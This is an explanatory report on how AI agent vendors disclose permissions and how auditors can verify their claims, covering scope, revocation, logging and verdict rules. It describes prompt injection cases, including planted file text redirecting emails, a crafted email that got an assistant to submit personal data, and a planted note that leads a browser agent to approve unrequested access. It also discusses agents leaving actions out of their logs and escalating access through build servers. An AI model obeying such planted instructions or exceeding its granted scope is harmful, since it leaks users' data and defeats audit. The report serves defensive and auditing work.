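# What AI agent vendors should disclose about permissions, and how to verify it

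## What an agent's permissions are made of, and what vendors publish now

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as reading files, sending messages, running code, operating a web browser or spending money, often several in a row with little supervision. An agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot mostly causes harm when somebody acts on its answer. An agent's permissions (the access a person or organization has given it, and the rules for using that access) are therefore a large part of what a buyer has to understand before switching it on. Buyers can rarely inspect those rules themselves, so they rely on what the vendor publishes.

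The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model its inputs, carries out the model's actions and usually writes the log. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or runs a command.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types "summarize this folder and email it to our lawyer". *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, describes the loop that follows. The harness sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot open the folder itself, so it returns a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its inputs, here a file reader and the folder's location. The harness carries out the call and sends the contents of the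 files back to the model, which returns another tool call, and so on until the task is finished. The last call invokes the email tool with the lawyer's address and the summary.

The mail service is separate from the agent and requires proof that the agent may use this mailbox. In the arrangement that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, which builds on the widely used OAuth 2.0 standard, the employee signed in to an authorization server, the system that issues permissions, when connecting the mailbox and approved the access that the agent product requested. The server issued a grant, which is a recorded permission to do certain things with certain resources, and gave the harness an access token, the credential that carries the grant. The token identifies the agent, the employee and the range of access allowed. The harness attaches the token to the request, and the mail service checks it, either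 by verifying a signature or by querying the authorization server, and sends the email.

The employee never hands over a password. The draft also bars the model from accessing the token, because an attacker who manipulated the model could otherwise get it to disclose the token. Real products may fall short of this design. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that an IETF draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

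A buyer needs facts at four points along this path: scope, revocation, logging and injection defense.

Scope is the reach of the tools and tokens, which can be far wider than the task requires. Zhao describes a very similar hypothetical agent that summarizes a firm's documents and emails them. Its email tool has no limit on the recipient's domain, although the job involves only one outside lawyer. Someone who watched the agent send one correct email would not learn that it could have emailed anyone.

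Revocation matters if the employee disconnects the mailbox after the harness has read the folder but before it sends the email. The buyer needs to know whether the next call will fail, and how soon revocation takes effect, or whether a token already issued will keep working until it expires. Once the summary has reached the lawyer, revocation can't recall it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed.

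The harness can record the tool call, the authorization server can record the grant, and the mail service can record the delivery. These records come from different systems and may not agree, so a buyer who is told "we log everything" still doesn't know which records exist, what they contain or who can obtain them.

Injection defense concerns the contents of the folder. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, so that the agent acts for the attacker and against its user. It works because agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data, as Michael and Roesner (2026) put it in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The employee's request and the text of the files reach the model through the same channel. A file in the folder could contain a sentence directing the assistant to send a copy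 to a second address. The token would be valid and the email tool would work as designed. OpenAI has described a 2025 case in which outside researchers wrote an email that claimed the assistant had full authorization to process employee profiles and directed it to submit a name and address to a website. When a test user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee, the attack worked half the time, though such rates depend heavily on the test setup.

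### Why a model's documentation does not describe the agent

AI developers have published standardized descriptions of their models for years. The best known format is the model card, which covers topics such as a model's purpose, architecture and training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now trying to turn this practice into a standard. Its July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), defines a model as its architecture and parameters only, excluding even the filters that screen its output. The draft leaves the documentation of whole AI systems to future work, on the grounds that practice there is less mature.

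That definition leaves out almost everything the buyer wanted to know about the email to the lawyer. The list of tools, the approval step, the token and any rule about recipients all belong to the harness or to systems beyond it. A vendor could complete every part of the NIST model template without disclosing that its agent can email anyone.

Two modes of one product can also differ sharply. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's chat mode, they had to approve every action that came under a permission policy and found no way to turn the requests off. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set a permission policy, and the agent freely did things that needed permission in chat mode, including opening Gmail. Users could hardly have learned this from a description of the underlying model. All five products were closed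 source, so Michael and Roesner had to infer the rules from behavior, much as a customer would.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has criticized NIST's decision to cover only models. It objected that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST has some reason for caution, since vendors have not settled on a format, but there are candidates. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory of a deployed agent's tools, permissions, memory, approval steps and audit records, because existing documents mostly cover models, data and software components.

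Another candidate, already in use, is the "agent card" from Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents find and call one another. Each agent's server publishes a card, a small file at a predictable web address that describes what the agent does and how to authenticate to it. The provider can sign the card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) cautions that a signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. The same limit applies to any disclosure a vendor signs.

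Some vendors publish documents about their agents, such as system cards, which report on the testing and safeguards of a model or product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) opens by listing the agent's remote browser, terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. A security team can use such a list to start working out what the agent might reach.

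### Who reads these documents, and to decide what

The employee in the example decides whether to connect a mailbox and whether to approve a particular email. They need a few short, plain facts when they make each choice, because people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, according to research that Michael and Roesner cite.

The buyer's security team decides whether to allow the product, and with which tools and accounts. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for fuller agent cards, similar to nutrition labels, that would list an agent's tools, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has only the access it needs and hasn't inherited an employee's full rights. They expected executives to use the cards to see who owns an agent and how risky it is, and security staff to use the details to set technical limits.

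An auditor has the narrower job of deciding whether the evidence supports a particular statement, such as Zhao's example "a person approves every external email". A product description is of little use for this, because the auditor needs the exact policy and the records that would confirm or contradict the statement. A regulator has to judge whether a vendor has met its legal duties, and whether voluntary publication works well enough across the market or needs to be backed by a rule. The regulator can answer the second question only with comparable information about many products.

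### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to collect such information. It documents 30 agent products as they stood on December 31, 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), which has been running longer, instead scores 13 companies as model developers.

They began with 95 candidates, which they found by running research queries through language models and checked against other lists. To qualify, a product had to work with limited oversight, pursue complex goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls reliably on its own), change things in its environment and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to be important, which meant either attracting substantial public interest or having a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed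 certain safety commitments. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering and general-purpose. This left 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each of 30 products, 1,350 in all, using public material such as documentation, websites and demos. Each annotator covered particular fields across all the agents, which helps consistency, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also used a language model to look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. Companies then had four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded in some form, and only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments.

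Public information was missing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps were much larger in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Of those entries, 66% were empty for office platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. By contrast, 25 of the 30 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's general controls.

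One of the eight safety fields lists known incidents, and it was empty for 22 agents. An empty entry there may mean that the agent has had no known incidents, so it is odd to count it as a gap in disclosure. Without that field, 113 of 210 entries are still empty, a little over half, so the main finding still holds.

Staufer and colleagues credit four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. They print their entry for Claude Code in full as an example of a well-documented product. The entry relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run, for the risks evaluated, the internal results and the outside testing. That card has a section on agentic misuse, but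 it documents the model rather than Claude Code.

The Index did not set out to study permissions, and its fields match the four points in the email example only roughly.

| Point at which a buyer needs facts | What Staufer and colleagues found in public sources |
|---|---|
| Scope | 8 of 30 agents limit what their tools may do; 9 document a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's work |
| Revocation | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent; 4 have no documented way despite running autonomously |
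| Logging | 10 show detailed traces of the agent's actions; 6 show only summarized reasoning |
| Injection defense | 7 describe defenses against prompt injection |

Stopping an agent does not withdraw its access token, and a trace shown on the user's screen may not be saved. The Index has no separate field for token withdrawal or trace retention. It covers whether a user can revoke an approval only in a sub-question under approval requirements.

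Vendors of office platforms have a partial excuse for their empty fields. Customers choose many of the tools and triggers for the agents they build on these platforms, so the vendor cannot fully describe the finished agent in advance. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze Agents, where the customer decides whether actions require approval. But vendors could still publish the defaults, the available limits and their own test results. HubSpot names the firm that carried out its penetration test, an authorized attempt to break in, but does not give the method or the findings.

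The Index records only what vendors publish. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments on the agents, and a vendor with an empty entry may have tested its product thoroughly and kept the results private or shared them only with customers. A full entry does not guarantee that a product is secure. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those fields records its use in a cyber espionage campaign. The sample also leaves out specialized agents, favors large developers and may miss documents in languages other than English and Mandarin.

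It is also nearly a year old. The latest edition on the AI Agent Index website is the 2025 one, and Michael and Roesner note that commercial agents are changing rapidly. Buyers should treat the figures as a baseline from the end of 2025 and check the current documentation for each product.

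## What makes a vendor's claim checkable

A vendor can publish pages of claims about its agent that nobody could disprove. For example, a buyer can't name a record or test result that would contradict the claim that the agent is secure and keeps the user in control.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, before AI agents became common products. Many AI developers had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments to judge how likely they are to be true. They gave three reasons. People whom AI might harm, and their representatives, deserve the chance to scrutinize developers' claims. Users and policymakers can raise their standards once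 claims become verifiable. Without such claims, developers may cut corners on safety to get ahead of one another. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao applies this idea to single claims about deployed agents. A claim is auditable, in Zhao's definition, when it specifies four things:

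- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance which findings lead to which verdict

An auditor can tell without reading any logs that the claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. The definition includes who writes the records because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Zhao borrows the definition's structure from assurance, the branch of auditing in which an independent practitioner checks a company's statement against agreed criteria.

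An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that an action by the agent broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in question and each one complied. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

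More logging does not necessarily help with an undecidable claim. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on which Zhao also worked, shows that leaving a single required field out of a log can make a whole class of policies uncheckable, however many events the log contains. For example, if a policy requires a manager's approval and no entry identifies the approver, an auditor can't tell from the log whether a manager approved anything. The paper proposes measuring the share of an operator's policies that an auditor could decide from the operator's records, which would be a useful number for a buyer to request.

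Zhao also proves a lemma about when "undecidable" is the only safe answer. For example, an agent might have sent two emails in March, both with approval, or it might have sent those two and a third without approval, which it left out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong has to answer "undecidable". Better analysis of the log would not change this. The auditor needs another record that would differ between the two cases, such as the mail system's own list of deliveries.

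The proofs generously assume that the team under audit may omit actions from its log but never invents them, and that the independent writers are always accurate. In Zhao's example, these writers are other teams at the same firm, so an outsider who distrusts the whole firm would want at least one record from outside it.

### The email case

Zhao works through the method with the hypothetical document agent introduced earlier. Zhao invented this example for teaching and did not run an agent. In the example, the firm states that "a person approves every external email".

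Zhao turns this into the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm between March 1 and March 31, 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditor needs the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. The new claim is narrower than the firm's sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments.

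In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an unrestricted email tool and an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do, but not whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

In state B, all three records are consistent for one email. The authorization server logged that a user named Alvarez approved a grant at 10:02:11 on March 4. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery one second after that, with the same recipient and hash. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor must still match every other delivery in the same way to verify the claim about March.

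State C concerns an email to a press address on March 6. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, and the gateway logged the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email, which contradicts the claim.

Alvarez apparently clicked "yes", but this is still a violation because P-7 requires a grant for each email, and a confirmation is not a grant. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which shows only that the interface registered an event under a certain account. A grant comes from a separate system and specifies what the person approved. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues also says that a confirmation alone does not authorize an action. A firm with a looser policy than P-7 could have accepted the confirmation. The verdict doesn't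 settle whether Alvarez meant to send the email, and even a grant would not have shown that Alvarez understood what was in it.

An agent's own explanation of why it acted is even weaker evidence of permission. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats such explanations as untrusted. In its design, the agent must declare in fixed fields which tool it is using, what effect it expects and which policy rule applies. A server compares the declaration with facts it holds independently. A contradiction blocks the action, and no declaration can give the agent more access than it already had. In scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the checker let through none of the 96 clear contradictions. This shows that the checker follows its rules, but it is little evidence of how well it would work in live use.

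In state D, the agent's log entry for another email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries in other systems. A storage migration has destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the auditor cannot report a violation of P-7. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

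That recommendation matters because the three verdicts alone would reward careless record-keeping. A firm that loses the logs that would disprove its claim gets "undecidable", while a firm that kept them would get "contradicted". A buyer could address this by making the loss of a required log a breach of contract in itself.

### Why one exception is enough

The press email alone was enough to refute the claim, whatever happened with the other emails. Zhao proves more generally that if the records show an action that needed a grant, and a complete log of grants has none for it, then the claim is false in every version of events that fits the records.

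Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. If the gateway delivered 400 emails in March and the auditor has matched 399 of them to valid grants, the last one could still be a violation. Even 400 matches aren't enough if the agent could have sent email by a route that avoids the gateway, because an unapproved email could then be missing from every independent record. Signing the agent's own log doesn't solve this, since a signed log can still lack an email. The independent records must also show an approval for each action that covers its details, such as the recipient, rather than only that somebody approved something.

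Clean sample logs from a vendor are weak evidence for any claim that contains "every" or "never". A single well-documented incident can disprove such a claim.

### "Cannot", "did not" and "in x percent of attempts"

Vendors make historical, design and statistical claims, and each kind needs its own evidence. Historical claims, like the one P-7 led to, are about what an agent did or did not do in a certain period. Design claims are about what an agent cannot do. Statistical claims are about rates, such as the percentage of attacks that succeed.

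A design claim, such as "the agent cannot send email," needs evidence about the component that stops the action. A security team can check whether the agent's access token includes permission to send, then look for other routes, such as a browser in which the user is logged in to a mailbox. One successful attempt refutes the claim, but a year without incidents may only mean that nobody tried. If the only obstacle is that the model was trained to refuse, the vendor should publish a refusal rate instead of saying "cannot."

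To support claims about an agent's past runs, a vendor needs records that cover every action, not just a strict policy. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) points out that a policy of minimal access does not prove that an agent had minimal access at the time of an incident.

To check a statistical claim, a buyer needs to know what counted as an attempt and as a success, who designed the attempts, which version of the product was tested, and how many attempts were made. Even if none of 100 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 attempts, the limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits apply only to attempts of the same kind, and real attackers are free to try others.

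An average score can also hide large differences between data sources. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark that some of the same researchers built to test tools for detecting agents with more access than they need. One set of detection rules had an overall F1 of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. Its scores on the six sources of test data ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every agent scored 0.601 overall and narrowly beat the rules on two of the six sources.

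### Three vendor sentences, rewritten

OpenAI writes in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that "ChatGPT requests permission before taking actions of consequence". This claim is hard to check because "of consequence" is vague. Michael and Roesner saw the product's agent mode open Gmail without asking, but OpenAI could reply that opening a mailbox has no consequences. OpenAI could define the phrase better using examples from its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps. The actions listed there as ones that can need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing sharing settings and making a purchase. But under one of the settings on that page, higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied", and because of the "may", no event could contradict this.

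Claude in Chrome is a browser agent from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions, including making purchases, that Claude is prohibited from taking whatever permissions the user has set. The guide does not identify the component that would block a purchase, although the prohibition sounds like a design claim. The list also includes completing instructions from emails or web content. Anthropic's tests found that a small share of prompt injection attacks succeed, so for this item at least, "prohibited" must describe a rule that Claude can break. Two other statements in the guide seem to conflict. Claude doesn't pause to ask in the "Skip all approvals" mode, but it is also supposed to need explicit permission in every mode before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website. Until Anthropic clarifies which statement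 takes priority, nobody can write a decision rule for either.

The test result, from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, is an attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal) of 0.3% for the model Claude Fable 5. This is much closer to an auditable claim. Anthropic names the models and the safeguards that were switched on, explains that it replaced an older test because no attack succeeded any more, and notes that some attacks never reach the model. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or identify the version of the attack set, so 0.3% could mean one success in about 330 attempts or 30 in 10,000, and an outsider can't rerun the test.

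The table turns the three statements into auditable claims. They are illustrations, and neither company has made them.

| | Approval in ChatGPT's agent mode | Purchases by Claude in Chrome | Attacks on Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Rule 1.0: each email, file deletion, sharing change or purchase needs prior approval that names the recipient, file or amount | Rule 1.0: Claude makes no purchases | No more than 0.5% of attacks succeed, under version 1.0 of the grading rules |
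| Actions and period | All such actions in one firm's workspace in March | All charges in March to a card saved only in the browser profile that Claude uses | All attempts with a numbered set of attacks, against stated versions of the model and safeguards, in one week |
| Records and writers | Approval log (OpenAI); activity logs (the mail, file and payment services) | Card statement (the bank); session log (Anthropic) | Transcripts of all attempts (Anthropic); second grading (an outside tester) |
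| Decision rule | Contradicted by one action without a matching approval; supported if every action has one and no action can avoid the services' logs | Contradicted by one charge that the session log ties to Claude; supported if the complete statement shows no charges | Supported if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 0.5%; contradicted if all of it is above; otherwise undecidable |

The rewritten purchase claim covers less than the original. It describes only past charges, so a month without any would not prove that Claude is unable to buy things, and it misses purchases through a shop account with its own stored card. Its advantage is that the bank, which neither Anthropic nor the customer controls, keeps the main record. To check the approval claim, the buyer would first have to ask OpenAI whether it keeps such a log and would hand it over.

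### Which agent the claim is about

A claim can also fail because the buyer's agent differs from the one somebody tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a claim "bound" if readers can reliably use the product's name to identify the exact configuration the claim describes, and "unbound" if they can't. For ordinary software, a hash identifies the exact program. The name of an online AI service refers to whatever combination of model, instructions, filters and serving software the provider is running at the time. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it shortly before the update couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

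OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to responses so that developers can notice such changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this field for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to support a security claim, even the dated ones, which are meant to stay fixed. A new fingerprint shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters for a particular claim.

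Anthropic promises more on this point. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) never change under a given ID, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can. The 0.3% result above was measured with a safety classifier running, so it could change even if the model ID stays the same.

Short names are even less reliable. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows that "sonnet" selects Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 4.6 on its platform on Amazon's cloud and Sonnet 4.5 on Microsoft Foundry. The model can also change partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that safety checks pass certain requests from a Fable model to a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response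 identifies the model that wrote it. Such disclosure keeps a claim checkable, but Anthropic hasn't always provided it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, then dropped the policy when it drew a backlash soon after the model's release.

Outsiders can partly check a model's identity by questioning it. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by their answers to questions at the edge of their factual knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test without a false alarm, and then found that 7 of 28 services reselling access to well-known models gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. An inconsistent answer doesn't prove substitution, because *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may use undocumented settings that make the right model look like a different one. Factual questions also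 won't detect a new tool or a changed approval rule.

An agent's tools can change without the vendor doing anything. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a separate server, often run by another company, offer tools to the agent. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that when an administrator approves a server for an organization, ChatGPT freezes the list of tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator has reviewed them, and new actions are off by default. This is a sensible safeguard, but OpenAI does not notify administrators when an app needs review. A tool could also start doing something else under the same name and description, because freezing the list doesn't freeze the code behind it. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread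 on OpenAI's developer forum about apps submitted for publication, one reply explains that the list is locked at submission while tool calls still go to the developer's live server.

Approval rules can also change. When Claude in Chrome became generally available, Anthropic let it take actions without approval if it judges them safe, and one version of the product now does this by default. From then on, any claim that a person approves each of its actions had to be checked again.

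Zhao wants the record of each run to identify the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as the approval step. An auditor can then compare them with the documented versions, so that the buyer knows the deployed agent is the documented one. Vendors should also announce changes in advance and state which claims each change affects. It is reasonable to count a claim as affected if the change alters anything that the evidence for it depended on.

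| What changes | Claims that lapse | Claims that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Measured rates; anything that depends on the model's own restraint | Limits that a separate system enforces, such as a token without permission to send email |
| Safety classifiers, standing instructions or sampling settings | Measured rates; claims that a classifier blocks certain actions | Limits that a separate system enforces |
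| Tools, or the code behind them | Claims about what the agent can reach; rates measured with the old tools | Claims about actions that must still pass an unchanged gateway |
| Approval rules or defaults | Claims that a person approves certain actions | Claims about which accounts and files the agent can reach |

A historical claim about March remains true or false whatever happens in April. But the vendor can't carry the verdict forward past a change.

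### Rules about meaning

An auditor can check P-7 because recipients, hashes and times are easy to compare. Many buyers care more about promises such as "the agent discloses nothing confidential", which no log can settle. Even with the full text of every email, someone has to judge whether a sentence was confidential, and two competent reviewers could disagree. The answer may depend on a contract or on what the recipient already knew.

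Zhao accepts this and excludes such rules from the method's scope. Nian and colleagues also limit their method to rules that a machine can check. For example, a rule might ban external network calls after the agent has opened a certain class of data, unless the sensitive parts have been removed first.

A vendor that wants to offer more than a promise has two options. It can replace the rule with a narrower one about recorded facts, such as that the agent may open only folders a person has marked for release and may send email only to the client's domain. The narrower rule will have gaps. For example, the grant in P-7 covers the recipient and the attachment but not the text of the email, so an agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the message and still comply. Alternatively, the vendor can have people review a random sample of emails against a written definition of confidential material,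 then report how many contained such material and how often the reviewers disagreed. That would be a statistical claim, so it could not establish that the agent sends nothing confidential.

Zhao has not tested the method. The test Zhao describes would start with complete records that contain known violations. Testers would then delete fields, entries or the whole independent log, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they reported a violation that hadn't happened, and how long each check took. Until someone runs this test, nobody will know how much work it takes to check a busy agent, or what share of real vendor claims would be undecidable.

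## Scope: what the agent can actually reach

An agent's declared scope is what it may do according to the vendor or the configuration, such as reading files in a particular folder. Its effective scope is everything it can do, directly or through other tools and accounts. Buyers usually see only the declared scope, because that is what appears in documentation and on consent screens, but the possible damage depends on the effective scope.

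Permissions name tools, while people care about results. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that permission to send mail leaves open which mail. In their example, a user wants the agent to send one summary to Alice. The credential allows the agent to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so nothing enforces the user's restriction. Wei and Xiong propose that grants list effects instead: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. They have not measured how such a system works in practice, but the list is a good starting point for a disclosure.

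### Three agents that can do more than their descriptions suggest

Wei and Xiong note that a single page load can leak data. Suppose a research assistant can read a company's documents and load web pages, but has no tool for sending, editing or deleting anything, so its vendor might call it read-only. To load a page, it still has to send a request to a server, and the address in that request can contain any text. If the address ends with a customer's account number, whoever runs the server can find the number in its logs. Some websites also change something when a page loads, for example by confirming a subscription when someone opens a link.

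A coding agent may have permission to edit a project's files but no credentials for the company's live website. In many companies, a build server automatically tests and publishes changes through its own account, which has those credentials. If the agent edits a script that the build server runs, the new code runs with the build server's access. The agent's effective scope then includes the live website unless there is a safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve each change before the build server runs it. Something similar can happen on a laptop if an agent confined to one folder writes a script there and the developer later runs it from an account with full access.

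A browser agent often works in the user's own session, which *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) defines as the cookies and other browser data that websites use to recognize a signed-in user. The agent's requests carry the same data, so it needs no separate permission to access the user's bank or mailbox. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that without proper isolation, attackers can exploit such agents to compromise any data or service the browser can reach.

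An agent can even gain new permissions during a session. In one scenario from *The Agent Clicks Approve*, the user asks for a summary of a web page where an attacker has planted a note. The note says that an "access review" is blocking the work, recommends the default positive option, and links to another site's consent page. An agent that follows the note approves access the user never asked for.

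### Whose authority the agent uses

When an agent uses a person's logged-in browser, its requests look to websites like that person's. The sites can't easily apply stricter rules to the agent, and their logs may not show which of the two acted. A delegated token, like the one in the email example, can grant less access than the employee has and can identify both the agent and the employee. A company can also give the agent its own account, with whatever access an administrator chooses.

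A separate account makes the agent's actions easier to limit and trace, but it can also give people access to data they couldn't open themselves. If a shared agent's account can open every personnel file, an employee who can't open those files might ask the agent for a colleague's salary. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad access uses it for someone who lacks that access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid credential does not settle whether an action is allowed. The service must also check whose authority the agent is using, and for what task. Here, the agent should open a file only if the employee who asked could open it too.

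The identity an agent uses also affects which claims its vendor can make. Policy P-7, from Zhao's email example, allows only grants that a signed-in person approved, not those the agent obtained on its own behalf, so an agent that sends external attachments entirely under its own authority could not comply.

An agent can also do things with a combination of tools that it couldn't do with any one of them. For example, a tool that reads private files and a tool that loads web pages may each look harmless, but an agent with both can leak a private file. A vendor that rates the risk of each tool separately will miss this.

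Limits can fail to combine in the same way. Many products let an agent start sub-agents, which each handle part of the task. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents are each allowed one purchase, so together they buy two items when the user wanted one. Surapani and colleagues say that authority should only narrow as one agent passes it to another. That alone would not prevent the double purchase, since neither agent exceeds its own limit. Preventing it requires counting purchases across the whole task. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify such combined limits and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems.

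### Where a limit can be enforced

Complete mediation means that every action must pass a check the agent cannot bypass. Surapani and colleagues apply this long-standing security principle to tool calls. They say a system should check each call when it happens rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start.

A product can fall short of this in two ways. It may leave a route unchecked, for example by blocking deletions through its file tool but letting the agent run a delete command in a terminal. Or its checks may cover too little. Wei and Xiong argue that checking every call is not enough if the check doesn't cover what the call will do.

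The table ranks five places to put a limit, from the easiest to get around to the hardest.

| Where the limit is | What it can guarantee | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, though it can make violations rarer | Anything the model misreads or that an attacker persuades it to ignore |
| Second model that reviews actions | Nothing about any single action, though testers can measure how often it misses | Attacks designed to fool the reviewer too |
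| User prompt | The action waits for a click, if the harness enforces this | Requests that the user approves without reading or understanding |
| Deterministic check (fixed rules in ordinary software) | The same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer | Harmful actions in a form the rules don't cover, or in content the check can't inspect |
| Operating-system or network sandbox | Programs inside it can't reach files or servers outside the boundary, unless the sandbox has a flaw | Misuse of anything inside the boundary |

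Instructions have some effect. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites research in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. That is a good reason to include such a sentence, but it also shows how much an agent's compliance can depend on one line of text.

A deterministic check is only as reliable as its rules. Yan also cites a finding that the lists of forbidden commands shipped with products were 69.0% to 98.6% fragile. Such lists are hard to get right because many different commands can do the same thing. A list of permitted commands is safer because the check blocks anything not on it.

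The ranking orders limits by how hard they are to evade, and a limit that is hard to evade may still cover little. A network sandbox that allows connections to the mail service can't distinguish an email to the lawyer from an email to a journalist. That requires a check on the recipient, and a person may need to judge whether the attachment is appropriate. A product therefore needs several kinds of limit, and its vendor should say which kind enforces each restriction.

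Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed from 2024 to 2026, that let permissions vary by user. Twelve enforced their policies with deterministic checks, and a few of those also asked the user to decide. Others relied on a reviewing model or had a model write the enforcement code. Twelve were designed to spare users from writing detailed rules, for instance by accepting plain language or predicting a policy from the request. Eleven defined their policies formally. None of the 21 combined deterministic checks, easier rule-writing and formally defined policies, and none had formally verified its enforcement code. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions.

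### Written rules and built-in controls

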